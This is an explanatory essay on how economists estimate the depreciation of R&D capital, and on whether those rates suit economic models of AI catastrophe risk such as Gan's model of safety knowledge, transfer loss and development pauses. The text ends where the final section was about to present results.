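# Depreciation rates of research capital as a guide to the decay of AI safety knowledge

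## How economists turn research spending into a knowledge stock

Firms and governments pay for research and development (R&D) in one year and use the results for many years afterwards, so economists often treat past research as a kind of capital, like a factory. New spending adds to it, depreciation reduces it, and what remains helps to produce this year's output. The knowledge stock is the accumulated and still useful result of past research. Research capital is the same stock as economists usually measure it, by adding up R&D spending and subtracting depreciation. The depreciation rate is the share of the stock's value lost each year, and most studies assume that it is 15 percent.

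The depreciation rate of research capital has recently acquired a second use. Some models of the risk that an AI system causes a catastrophe include a stock of safety knowledge (methods and findings that make a catastrophe less likely), and modelers must choose how fast that stock decays. Economists' estimates are an obvious source for this number, but whether they are suitable depends on what they measure, which depends on how economists build a stock of research capital and what they count as a loss.

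### The perpetual inventory method

Much of this work starts from a framework that Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, set out for a practical purpose: he wanted to know how much R&D contributes to economic growth. He wrote output as a function of ordinary inputs such as labour and machinery, a term K for the state of technical knowledge, and everything that nobody measures. Since K has no meter attached to it, he tied it to a weighted sum of past spending:

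K(t) = w₀R(t) + w₁R(t−1) + w₂R(t−2) + …

Here R(t) is inflation-adjusted R&D spending in year t, and each weight w is the fraction of a year's spending that still counts toward the knowledge stock. Griliches admitted that it was "quite presumptuous" to combine so many kinds of knowledge in one index, but argued that national output figures already combine things as different as wheat and haircuts.

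Nobody can estimate dozens of separate weights, so researchers impose a pattern on them. In the usual pattern each year's spending keeps the same fraction, 1 − d, of its remaining value from one year to the next, where d is the depreciation rate. The long sum then collapses into a single line:

K(t) = (1 − d)K(t−1) + R(t)

Economists calculate this year's knowledge stock by taking last year's stock, subtracting depreciation and adding new research spending. This is called the perpetual inventory method. Statisticians already used it for buildings and equipment. Young and Musgrave of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis explain that statisticians add up past investment and deduct whatever owners have discarded or has depreciated. According to Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, Griliches and his co-authors applied the same formula to research by analogy with ordinary capital.

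One assumption that comes with the analogy is that d is constant. Mead (2007), in *R&D Depreciation Rates in the 2007 R&D Satellite Account*, chose rates for the Bureau's experimental R&D accounts and kept the constant-rate pattern only because no clear evidence supported another. The formula also counts every dollar equally, so doubling a budget doubles the knowledge it adds. Griliches noted that this rules out diminishing returns to a single year's research, and he did not think the available data could test this assumption.

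Suppose a firm starts with no knowledge stock and spends 100 a year on research, and the stock depreciates by 15 percent a year. The stock is 100 after the first year, 185 after the second and 257 after the third. The additions stay the same size while the losses grow with the stock, so the stock levels off where the two are equal, at 100 divided by the depreciation rate. That level is about 667 at 15 percent depreciation and 250 at 40 percent.

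If the firm then shuts its laboratory, the stock of 667, which loses 15 percent a year, shrinks to about 409 after three years. The stock of 250, which loses 40 percent a year, shrinks to 54. The stock with the slower depreciation rate was 2.7 times as large as the other while spending continued, and is more than 7 times as large three years after it stops.

A half-life is often easier to picture than a depreciation rate. It is the time a stock takes to lose half its value when nothing new is added, and it equals ln(0.5)/ln(1 − d), where d is the depreciation rate.

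| Depreciation rate per year | Half-life | Stock from steady spending of 100 a year | Stock three years after spending stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 13.5 years | 2,000 | 1,715 |
| 15 percent | 4.3 years | 667 | 409 |
| 40 percent | 1.4 years | 250 | 54 |
| 100 percent | none | 100 | 0 |

(Some authors write decay as a continuous exponential, and the same figure then means something slightly different. A continuous rate of 15 percent gives a half-life of 4.6 years, and one of 40 percent gives 1.7 years.)

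In the bottom row of the table, d is 100 percent, so last year's stock drops out of the formula and K(t) = R(t). The "stock" is then just this year's spending, which is a flow. When d is zero, the stock is the sum of all spending to date. A model in which only current effort matters and one in which all past effort counts in full therefore differ only in the value of d, and every other model of this family lies between them. The length of the period also matters, because knowledge that lasts six months behaves like a flow in yearly figures and like a stock in monthly ones. Griliches described research capital in similar terms, as an alternative to "expensing" R&D, which means charging it in full as a cost of the current year. Hall advises against simply adding up past spending, as a model with d at zero does, because old research then gets too much weight and the total depends heavily on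 how many years of records a firm has.

### Starting values and lags

Records of spending begin in some particular year, and research began earlier, so the formula needs a stock to start from. The usual solution is to assume that spending had been growing at a steady rate g. The stock then grows at g as well, which means K(t) = (1 + g)K(t−1). Substituting this into the formula and solving gives

K(t−1) = R(t)/(g + d)

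The opening stock equals the first recorded year's spending divided by the sum of the growth rate and the depreciation rate. With spending of 100, growth of 5 percent and depreciation of 15 percent, the opening stock is 500.

In *2007 R&D Satellite Account Methodologies*, Sliker (2007) credits the technique to a 1980 paper by Griliches. He needed it because the R&D figures available to the Bureau of Economic Analysis began in 1956, only three years before the first stocks it wanted to publish. In the example, starting from zero would give a stock of 272 after three years, when the correct figure is 579. Sliker estimated g by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of early spending, and got growth of between 6.5 and 9.7 percent a year depending on the industry. He also followed the Bureau's practice of depreciating half of the current year's spending, a compromise about when in the year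 spending becomes stock. This makes a small difference, lowering the example's 667 to 617.

Errors in the starting value of the stock fade at the depreciation rate. A bad guess hardly matters after six years if the rate is 40 percent, but it distorts the stock for decades if the rate is 5 percent. An analyst who thinks knowledge depreciates slowly therefore needs good data on past research spending.

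The plain formula also leaves out the delay between spending and use. A project may run for more than a year, the firm may hesitate before using the result, and customers need time to find out about a new product. Griliches expected that, averaged over many projects, these delays would make the effect of spending follow a rather flat bell curve over time. For commercial research, he put the peak effect at three to five years after the spending, with little of the result still private after about ten years.

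A simple fix is to replace R(t) with R(t − L), where L is the lag in years. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2016) uses a two-year lag in its model of R&D and profits. It cites a 2010 US survey in which the lag averaged 1.94 years, and *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags* (Pakes and Schankerman, 1984), which gives a range of 1.2 to 2.5 years. According to Li and Hall, most earlier work used a lag of zero or one year. When spending is constant, a lag doesn't change the level at which the stock settles, but it delays any later change. The firm that closes its laboratory keeps its stock of 667 for two more years before the decline begins. When spending grows, the lag also makes the stock smaller. With a two-year lag and spending growth of 5 percent a year, the stock is about 9 percent smaller.

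### Why a knowledge stock loses value

Use wears out a truck but not a chemical process, a difference that Pakes and Schankerman thought economists had overlooked. Earlier researchers had commonly assumed depreciation rates of 4 to 7 percent for research, as if its returns faded about as fast as the physical productivity of ordinary capital goods. But if use does not wear knowledge out, its depreciation must have other causes: forgetting, obsolescence, or the owner's loss of exclusivity.

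Forgetting is the loss of the knowledge itself. Griliches remarked that research results are found in people and oral tradition as well as in patents, books and blueprints, but his account of depreciation does not mention forgetting. When people leave a firm, it can lose techniques that nobody wrote down. Only that firm is worse off, unless nobody else has the knowledge, in which case everyone is.

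With obsolescence, by contrast, the knowledge survives intact but loses value when something newer replaces it or changes the problem it solved. In an example from Griliches, a firm spends 100 to develop a product, and a rival then spends 50 on a version that is 10 percent better. The rival may find this worthwhile because it can capture most of the first firm's earnings for half the outlay. Adding up the spending gives research capital of 150, but measured by what the research can do, the total has risen only from 100 to 110. An accountant can arrive at 110 either by counting only 10 of the rival's 50 as a net addition, which records no depreciation, or by counting all 50 and writing 40 off the older stock as depreciation.

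Some of the knowledge behind a product outlasts the product. Hall, in *Returns to R&D and the depreciation problem*, a set of slides on bringing R&D into national accounts, points out that much R&D is product development, which goes out of date easily. But the knowledge a firm gains along the way is cumulative and may keep substantial value for society and even for the firm.

The remaining cause of depreciation is the loss of exclusivity. A firm earns money from knowledge partly because its rivals do not have it, and the advantage ends when they copy the invention or the patent expires. Pakes and Schankerman observe that putting knowledge to productive use tends to reveal it, as do scientists who change employers. Use can therefore lower the value of knowledge to its owner, even though it does not wear the knowledge out.

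Copying can reduce what knowledge earns for its owner (its private value) without reducing what it is worth to everyone (its social value). An example that Griliches wrote to make a point about productivity statistics also shows this. Suppose a faster colour film costs $1 a roll to make. An inventor with a watertight patent sells 5,000 rolls at a price well above cost. If every manufacturer may make the film, the price falls to $1 and customers buy 10,000 rolls. The inventor's profit disappears, so by the private measure the knowledge has lost all its value. Griliches calls the loss of privacy "a private loss, not a social one," since the film is as good as before and twice as many rolls are in use.

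He concluded that social depreciation rates should be lower than private ones, but could say little more. For research by universities and public agencies, he expected lower depreciation and longer lags, but could not see where evidence would come from. Mead similarly argues that research capital may become obsolete faster for a single firm than for its industry, since other firms may be using what one firm loses. Estimates of the returns to research are also uncertain. In their survey *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009) found that social returns generally exceed private ones, but that many of the social estimates are imprecise.

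The main difficulty in applying these depreciation rates to AI safety knowledge is that a rate inferred from a firm's profits or share price combines several causes of decline. Those figures will fall whether the firm's engineers have forgotten something, a better product has appeared, or a rival has copied the firm's product, but copying does no damage to the knowledge itself.

### Why the rate is hard to observe

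An economist can look up what a five-year-old truck sells for, but research rarely has a resale price. Li and Hall note that firms develop most research capital for their own use, and that most of it has no market in which unconnected buyers and sellers set a price.

Replacement cost, the usual substitute for a market price, does not help much either. Hall asks what it would mean to replace a knowledge stock, and the cost depends on who is replacing it and why. A firm may pay nothing to spread its existing knowledge over more output, and an outsider may be able to imitate that knowledge cheaply. If a patent protects it, a newcomer has to buy a licence or invent a way round the patent, which may be expensive.

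The depreciation rate is hard to infer from how a firm's output responds to research it did one, five or ten years ago, because firms' research budgets barely change. In the earlier example of a firm that spends 100 every year, research might contribute 50 a year to sales. If the depreciation rate is 15 percent, that 50 comes from a stock of 667, or 0.075 per unit. If the rate is 40 percent, it comes from a stock of 250, or 0.20 per unit. Both rates fit the firm's books perfectly while spending stays at 100, and they imply different sales only when the budget rises or falls sharply.

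Real budgets are almost that steady. In data on US manufacturing firms from 1974 to 2003, Hall found a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithm of R&D spending in one year and in the next. The variance of R&D growth rates within firms was only about 4 percent of the variance in levels. She concludes that estimates of the separate effects of different years' research are very unstable, which she blames on the lack of natural experiments. Griliches gave much the same warning in 1979 and advised assuming a plausible shape for the lags instead of trying to estimate them in such detail from the data.

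There may also be no single depreciation rate. Hall stresses that the private rate depends on the firm's own behaviour, its competitors' behaviour and, to some extent, the progress of public science, so there is no reason to expect it to be constant over time or the same for two firms. Economists have still published estimated rates, which they get by assuming something else, often that research earns a normal rate of return, and then working out which depreciation rate would fit the firm's sales, profits or share price.

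## How models of AI catastrophe risk use a stock of safety knowledge

A firm's knowledge stock helps it make what it sells, so the stock affects sales, profits and share prices. Safety knowledge makes a catastrophe less likely, but financial accounts do not record avoided catastrophes. Modelers therefore have to specify directly how much a unit of safety knowledge lowers the risk and whether that unit lasts.

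### Hazard rates and cumulative hazard

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and the total is the cumulative hazard, H. In an example from Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month lasts for a year and gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is

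P = 1 − e^(−H)

which here is about 11 percent. The exponential appears because surviving the year means surviving every short interval in it, and the product of all those survival chances is e^(−H).

In the formula, probability rises more slowly as the cumulative hazard grows. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, a fall of 25 percentage points. Halving a cumulative hazard of 0.10 lowers the probability from 9.5 to 4.9 percent, a fall of less than 5 points. The same piece of safety knowledge can therefore lower the probability by many percentage points or only a few, depending on how much danger the modeler assumed at the start.

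### Three ways to include safety research

The simplest treatment has no knowledge stock. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, asks what share of national income people should give up to lower a one-time risk of human extinction. He writes that risk as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the part of it that spending can remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α is how effective the spending is. In his baseline the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove half of it, and a full year of GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. By his formula this lowers the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent.

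Jones treats the ten years as a single period, with the risk arriving at the end. A dollar spent in the first year protects as well as a dollar spent in the tenth, as if safety knowledge did not depreciate during the decade. The model does not separately include research from before the period, and nothing carries over to a later one. Jones can omit a decay parameter only because protection matters at just one date in the model.

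*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) treats safety technology as a stock that some scientists add to, while others improve the technology for producing consumer goods. Workers use the safety technology to produce Q, called safety output here. The hazard rate is a constant multiplied by C^ε·Q^(−β), where C is total consumption, so it rises with consumption and falls with safety output. It depends on current effort as well as past research. If the safety workers leave, the hazard rises at once, even though the technology they used remains. The technology does not depreciate, because the equation for its growth has no term for loss.

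The economist Li Gan models a single AI company with a stock of safety knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard rate by e^(−S). In his baseline, the stock does not decay, but he also considers a case in which knowledge loses value as AI becomes more capable.

| Model | What reduces the risk | Form of the reduction | Loss of safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Spending within one period | Removable risk shrinks exponentially with spending | None; the model has no stock |
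| Aschenbrenner | Safety technology and the workers who use it | Power law, Q^(−β) | None |
| Gan | Accumulated safety knowledge | e^(−S) | None in the baseline; a variant ties loss to capability |

The meaning of a depreciation rate depends on whether the model uses a power law or an exponential. If Aschenbrenner's safety output fell by 15 percent and its exponent, β, were 1, the hazard would rise by about 18 percent, whatever the initial level of output. If Gan's S fell by 15 percent, the increase would depend on the size of the stock. The hazard would rise by about 26 percent if S were initially 1.55, and by about 84 percent if it were 4.05. This is because S is already a logarithm, so each extra unit divides the hazard by the same factor. A modeler who takes a 15 percent rate from the economics of research therefore has to decide which quantity it applies to.

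### Gan's model step by step

The company divides its computing power among paying customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. Gan follows the company through a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The capability index, F, runs from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end.

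At full speed, the company puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Capability rises slowly at first, then fast, because computing power keeps growing and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. The capability index reaches its halfway point only after about 15 months.

Safety knowledge grows according to

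dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s)

Here σ is the yield, the amount of knowledge the company gains from a month of safety research when it devotes its usual 5 percent of computing power to it. The multiplier y(s) adjusts the yield for a larger or smaller share, s. Half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power, such as what the company learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns. If the company moved all its computing power into safety research, the share would be 20 times as large, but learning would be only 2.74 times as fast. The perpetual inventory method has no multiplier like y(s).

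The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The terms in brackets describe the danger without any safety knowledge. State hazard, h(F), comes from using a model of a given capability, and it accumulates each month. Step hazard, k(F), comes from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slower development therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged, unless the company uses the time to learn something.

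The factor e^(−S) applies to both kinds of hazard. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard at any given capability and speed. In the baseline, ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, which removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a companion paper on international agreements, gives the yearly effect as a rise in S of 1.03, which multiplies later hazards by 0.36.

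Over 18 months at full speed, S reaches 1.55. This lowers the final model's hazard rate from 5.6 a month, the rate with no safety knowledge, to 1.20. A hazard rate can exceed 1, and if a rate of 1.20 continued for a month, the probability of catastrophe would be about 70 percent. The danger near the end is therefore very high even with the knowledge, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

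### Where the numbers come from

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe, and he takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI. In the group's worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan's model treats catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The group judged that the probability would fall to about 40 percent if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk.

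Gan treats the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues at its usual share and computing power stays constant. He then finds the yield at which this pause would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent, which requires cumulative hazard to fall from 1.386 to 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018 because the first model is slightly dangerous, so the knowledge gained has to reduce the original 1.386 to 0.493, about 36 percent of its former size. Twelve months of research achieve this if each month adds 0.086 to S.

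The result is sensitive to both judgments. If the group had expected regulation to leave a 60 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 40 percent, the same calculation would give a yield of about 0.037, less than half the original value. Gan also treats the regulated case as a pause and labels this a modeling assumption. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan takes the takeoff length and the two probabilities from the AI Futures Project, assumes the 5 percent safety share and the returns to safety research, and fits the yield.

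Other forecasters are much less pessimistic. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the risk of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. He reran the scenario with the risk at full speed set to 25, 10 and 5 percent, scaling down the effect of the pause to match. The safety productivity a regulator needs did not change, because the regulator's limit on the hazard shrank along with the hazard.

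The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge neither depreciates nor loses value when models grow stronger, according to another companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

### Transfer loss

A technique that makes today's model safe may do less for a much stronger one. Transfer loss is the share of safety knowledge that stops protecting as AI capability rises, whatever time has passed. Gan adds it to the equation for S:

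dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s) − d · (dF/dt) · S

The new term removes knowledge in proportion to both the stock and the gain in capability. If capability rises by ΔF, the company's existing knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−d·ΔF) of its value. Gan sets d to ln 2, so half of the knowledge held at the start of the takeoff period survives to the end. He cites no evidence for this value, and half is a round number that illustrates the effect of a large loss.

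The parameter d measures the loss of knowledge as capability rises, not the loss per year. If the company stops developing stronger models, dF/dt is zero and nothing is lost, however long the pause lasts. At full speed, an initial stock loses about 18 percent of its value in the first 12 months, when capability is still rising slowly. In the last three months, capability rises from one half to 1, and 29 percent of the remaining older knowledge is lost. Comparing transfer loss with a yearly rate therefore requires an assumption about how fast capability rises.

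Transfer loss is a form of obsolescence, and the equation has no term for forgetting. S would not fall even if a company paused for ten years, replaced its entire safety staff and lost its records.

Only the oldest knowledge loses as much as half. Knowledge that the company gains midway loses less because it has less development ahead of it. At full speed, S ends at about 0.94 with transfer loss and 1.55 without it, so the company keeps about 61 percent of everything it learned.

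Neither Jones nor Aschenbrenner gives safety knowledge a yearly decay rate, and Gan ties its loss to capability instead. None of the three models uses a decay parameter from the economic literature on research depreciation or a measured alternative.

### Fixed and refitted hazards

One way to add transfer loss to the model is to leave h(F) and k(F) unchanged, so that without safety knowledge each AI system would be exactly as dangerous as before. Gan calls this convention fixed hazards. Protection is now weaker at every capability level above the first, so the risk rises. By his equations, cumulative hazard at full speed increases from 1.386 to about 2.07, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 87.4 percent. Much of the increase comes near the end, where the hazard rate reaches 2.2 a month instead of 1.20.

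The other option is to keep the forecast of 75 percent and change the hazard functions to fit it. With transfer loss, this means multiplying h(F) and k(F) by about 0.67. Gan calls the results normalized hazards. The modeler in effect concludes that AI systems without safety knowledge are a third less dangerous than the baseline assumed, because otherwise the weaker protection would push the risk above 75 percent.

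The right option depends on whether the 75 percent already accounts for early safety work losing its value. If the forecaster expected early work to stop helping with later models, the loss is already included, and adding it while holding the hazards fixed would count it twice. If the forecaster assumed that safety work keeps its value, the risk should go up. The AI Futures Project's figure is a single judgment about the whole takeoff period, so the number alone doesn't show which assumption was made.

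The choice between fixed and refitted hazards can change whether a policy appears to help. Gan tests a rule that slows development whenever the hazard rate would exceed 0.0492 a month, in a case where safety research is half as productive as in the baseline. Compared with full-speed development, the rule lowers the risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent with fixed hazards but raises it from 75 to 81.6 percent with refitted hazards. Because safety research is weak in this case, the rule slows the company for a long time, and a low hazard over many months can add up to more risk than a high hazard that passes quickly.

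### How transfer loss changes the results

Gan examines transfer loss mainly through a 12-month pause in capability research. During the pause, the company moves the freed computing power into safety research, so it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. Afterwards, it develops stronger models at the original pace. Gan refits the hazards so that the risk without a pause is always 75 percent. He also tries a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, because better AI systems may also be better at safety research.

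| Productivity of safety research at the end | Initial knowledge that survives | Best month to start the pause | Points of risk removed by starting at once | Points removed by starting in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100 percent | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | 100 percent | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | 50 percent | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | 50 percent | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

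In the baseline, an immediate pause lowers risk by 60.2 percentage points, to about 15 percent. With transfer loss, it lowers risk by 44.4 points, to about 31 percent, which is still a large reduction but leaves about twice as much risk as in the baseline.

If the hazard functions are held fixed rather than refitted, the pause lowers the risk from 87.4 percent to about 42 percent. This estimate comes from scaling the refitted result back up, which works because cumulative hazard is proportional to the hazard functions. The fall of roughly 45 points is almost the same as with refitted hazards, but the remaining risk is about 42 percent instead of 31 percent.

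Adding only transfer loss barely changes the timing of the pause. The best start moves from the first day to month 2.1, which gains 0.03 points. Waiting would let the new knowledge lose less of its value, but the company would have less protection in the meantime, and the two effects almost cancel. Rising productivity alone does not justify waiting either.

By month 9.2 the company has covered about 18 percent of the capability range. Safety research is then 22 percent more productive than at the start, and 57 percent of what the company learns will survive to the end, instead of 50 percent. Together, these two effects mean that a pause at that point gives the final model about 39 percent more protective knowledge, measured in S, than an immediate pause would. The later pause reduces risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for the immediate one. This gain of 3.1 points is small compared with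 the roughly 15 points of risk reduction lost to transfer loss.

A longer takeoff period makes timing somewhat more important. When Gan stretches it to 36 months and keeps productivity constant, transfer loss moves the best start to month 21.3, and waiting until then gains about 1.1 points.

Transfer loss has a larger effect on what a regulator can promise. Suppose the regulator wants to keep the hazard rate below 0.0492 a month and delay no stage of development by more than a year. Gan studies a plan in which the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original path and puts all spare computing power into safety. In the baseline, the plan meets both limits if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times its fitted value. With transfer loss and refitted hazards, that threshold rises to 1.07, so the plan fails at the fitted value, which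 the model treats as its central case.

Less drastic rules also become less effective. A rule that reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lowers risk by 58.6 points in the baseline and by 47.2 points with transfer loss. The rule that caps the hazard rate lowers risk by 10.5 points in the baseline but raises it by 1.9 with transfer loss. These figures from Gan again use refitted hazards, and he adjusts each rule so that it delays development by a year.

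All of these exercises keep the initial yield at 0.086, which Gan fitted on the assumption that knowledge lasts. With transfer loss, the pause he used for that fit would leave a risk of about 53 percent instead of 40 percent. Someone who accepts transfer loss and both of the AI Futures Project's probabilities, 75 and 40 percent, would have to assume a higher yield, because refitting the hazards alone restores only the 75 percent. With a higher yield, the harm from transfer loss would look smaller.

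A decay parameter can greatly affect the amount of risk but have much less effect on the choice between policies. Gan's paper on the allocation of computing power compares 13 versions of how safety research works, some with imperfect transfer, and holds the hazard functions fixed. A regulator has to choose constant shares of computing power for customers, capability research and safety research before learning which version is true. In the ten versions where safety research does not also speed up capability, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.28 points higher than if the regulator had known the true version and chosen the best shares from the same menu. The regulator would choose nearly the same shares with or without transfer loss, so a mistake about transfer loss would mainly affect the estimate of risk.

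## Estimates from firms' output and stock-market value

A modeler of AI risk who looks to the economics of research for a decay rate will mostly find 15 percent a year. Economists settled on this figure while studying how research affects firms' output, and the exact rate hardly matters for that question. When they tried to measure the rate itself, from output and from share prices, their estimates ranged from below zero to more than 40 percent.

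### Why output says little about the rate

The production-function method starts from an equation for what a firm produces:

Y = B · L^α · A^β · K^γ

Y is output, usually measured as sales adjusted for inflation. L is labour, A is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, K is research capital, and B covers everything else that affects output, including good management. The exponent γ is the elasticity of output with respect to research capital. If γ is 0.1, a firm with 10 percent more research capital than an otherwise identical firm produces about 1 percent more. Economists estimate the exponents by finding the values that best fit data from many firms.

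Economists cannot calculate a firm's research capital, K, without assuming a depreciation rate, so one test is to calculate K at several rates and see which fits the firms' records best. Griliches and Mairesse (1984) tried this in *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*, using data on 133 large US companies from 1966 to 1977. The results below assume that doubling every input doubles output. The "all data" estimates pool every observation, so they mostly compare firms with one another, while the "within firms" estimates compare each firm with itself over time.

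| Assumed depreciation rate | Elasticity, all data | Average squared error | Elasticity, within firms | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.172 | 0.0202 |
| 15 percent | 0.073 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.0204 |
| 30 percent | 0.079 | 0.096 | 0.137 | 0.0204 |

The pooled data fit very slightly better with a depreciation rate of 30 percent, and the changes within firms fit very slightly better with a rate of zero. Both differences are too small to determine the rate. Griliches and Mairesse had hoped to estimate the speed of obsolescence, but the data "did not prove to be informative enough."

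The reason is again that research budgets change steadily. When spending R grows at a constant rate g, research capital is roughly R/(g + d), as in the formula for an opening stock. If every firm's spending grows by 5 percent a year, raising the depreciation rate d from 15 to 40 percent divides every firm's stock by 2.25. A firm that had twice its rival's research capital still has twice as much, so the estimated elasticity is the same. Growth and depreciation can also differ between firms. As Hall explains, a separate constant for each firm absorbs such differences as long as they stay about the same over time.

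The estimated return on research does depend on d. The gross return is the extra output per year from one more unit of research capital, or γY/K, and the net return is what remains after subtracting depreciation. Take a firm with sales of 1,000, research spending of 50 that grows by 5 percent a year, and an elasticity of 0.1:

| Assumed depreciation rate | Research capital | Gross return | Net return |
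|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1,000 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 500 | 20 percent | 15 percent |
| 15 percent | 250 | 40 percent | 25 percent |
| 40 percent | 111 | 90 percent | 50 percent |

All four rows describe the same firm with the same sales, so an economist who doesn't know the depreciation rate could conclude that its research earns either 10 percent or 50 percent.

### How 15 percent became the convention

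Griliches and Mairesse chose a depreciation rate of 15 percent because it gave one of the "better and most sensible looking measures" of research capital. According to Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), several teams varied the rate between about 8 and 25 percent and found little or no change in the estimated effect of research on output. *Exploring the relationship between R&D and productivity in French manufacturing firms* (Hall and Mairesse, 1995) reports one of these tests. Most researchers therefore kept the 15 percent that Griliches had used in his early work.

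So researchers kept the conventional rate because any rate in that range would have given similar estimates of elasticities. The choice of rate matters more in a risk model, where the modeler needs to know how much protection old knowledge still provides.

Griliches and Mairesse also estimated the weight of older research from the data instead of assuming a constant depreciation rate. Research from the last two years had a strong effect. The weight was about 0.22 for research three or four years old, where a 15 percent rate would give 0.57. It was still about 0.22 for research about eleven years old, where a 15 percent rate would give 0.17. If this pattern is real, much of the value of research disappears within a few years and the rest lasts a long time, so a single rate would overstate the value remaining in the middle years and understate it in the later ones. The evidence is weak, and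 Griliches and Mairesse concluded that they could not answer detailed questions about timing with their data.

### Working backwards from a normal return

Output alone does not reveal the depreciation rate, so Hall worked backward from the return that investors require. She assumed that firms invest in research until the last dollar earns that return after depreciation. If research earns 25 percent before depreciation and investors require 10 percent, the remaining 15 percent must be depreciation.

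The difficulty is that the gross return depends on K, and K depends on the depreciation rate. In the simplest version of the method, the gross return γY/K must equal r + d, where r is the required return. Replacing K with R/(g + d) gives

γY/R = (r + d)/(g + d)

The left side contains only the elasticity, sales and research spending. The right side contains d twice. When the required return equals the growth rate of spending, the fraction is 1 for any d, so the data contain no information about depreciation. Hall points out that the two rates were close in much of her sample.

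Even when they differ, the answer is fragile. For the firm in the example, which spends 5 percent of sales on research, assume that investors require 10 percent:

| Estimated elasticity | Implied depreciation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | −30 percent |
| 0.055 | 45 percent |
| 0.06 | 20 percent |
| 0.065 | 12 percent |
| 0.10 | 0 percent |
| 0.15 | −2.5 percent |

Raising the elasticity from 0.055 to 0.065 cuts the implied depreciation rate from 45 to 12 percent. Hall's elasticity estimates for five-year periods have standard errors between 0.010 and 0.014, so an ordinary sampling error is as large as this 0.010 difference in elasticity. The implied rate is also negative at both ends of the table, where research appears either very unproductive or very productive.

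Hall used a more careful version, which compares research capital with ordinary capital. A firm that minimizes its costs should have

γ/β = (cost of research capital × K)/(cost of ordinary capital × A)

where the cost of capital is the required return plus depreciation, adjusted for price changes. This comparison does not require perfect competition, because a firm's market power and economies of scale affect both elasticities in the same proportion and cancel out. She assumed that ordinary capital depreciates by 10 percent a year and that investors require the interest rate on US Treasury bills plus 5 percent. Her equation still contains the fraction (r + d)/(g + d), so it has the same weakness.

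### Reading research capital from share prices

Share prices offer another way to estimate the rate. A company's market value depends on the profits that investors expect from everything it owns, including the results of its research. The market-value method treats a company as a bundle of assets and asks how much each asset adds to the price:

V = q(A + bK)

V is the company's market value, and q is a premium or discount that applies to all its assets. The coefficient b is the value investors place on a dollar of research capital, compared with a dollar of ordinary capital.

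Hall first built K at the conventional 15 percent and then estimated b. A result of 0.5 would mean that a dollar of measured research capital is worth only 50 cents. One explanation is that the true depreciation rate is above 15 percent, so K includes old research that has already lost its value. To turn b into a depreciation rate, Hall assumed that this is the only explanation and that investors would value a correctly measured dollar of research capital the same as a dollar of ordinary capital. The reason for the second assumption is that if research capital were worth more than it cost, firms would do more research until the advantage disappeared.

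These assumptions give the equation

b = [(1 − d)/(1 − 0.10)] × [(g + 0.15)/(g + d)]

The first bracket accounts for another year of depreciation, because market value is measured at the end of the year. The second corrects the stock for having used a depreciation rate of 15 percent instead of the true rate. For the whole sample, b was 0.503 and research spending at the median firm grew by 5.9 percent a year. The equation then gives a depreciation rate of about 27.5 percent.

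In this calculation, unlike the production-function one, a lower b always implies a higher depreciation rate, and a small error in b causes only a moderate error in the rate. But the method depends entirely on the assumption that depreciation explains the low valuation.

### Both methods on the same firms

Hall applied the two methods to publicly traded US manufacturers from 1974 to 2003. She divided these years into six periods and in each one kept only the firms with complete records, which left 16,750 yearly observations. These are about a quarter of the original data but cover more than three quarters of the research spending by publicly traded manufacturers. The median firm had 2,500 employees and sales of $300 million in 1996 prices.

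Researchers' wages and laboratory equipment normally appear both in a firm's R&D budget and in its figures for labour and ordinary capital. This double counting makes research look less productive than it is, so Hall made a rough correction for it. Her corrected results from output appear below beside her preferred results from market value.

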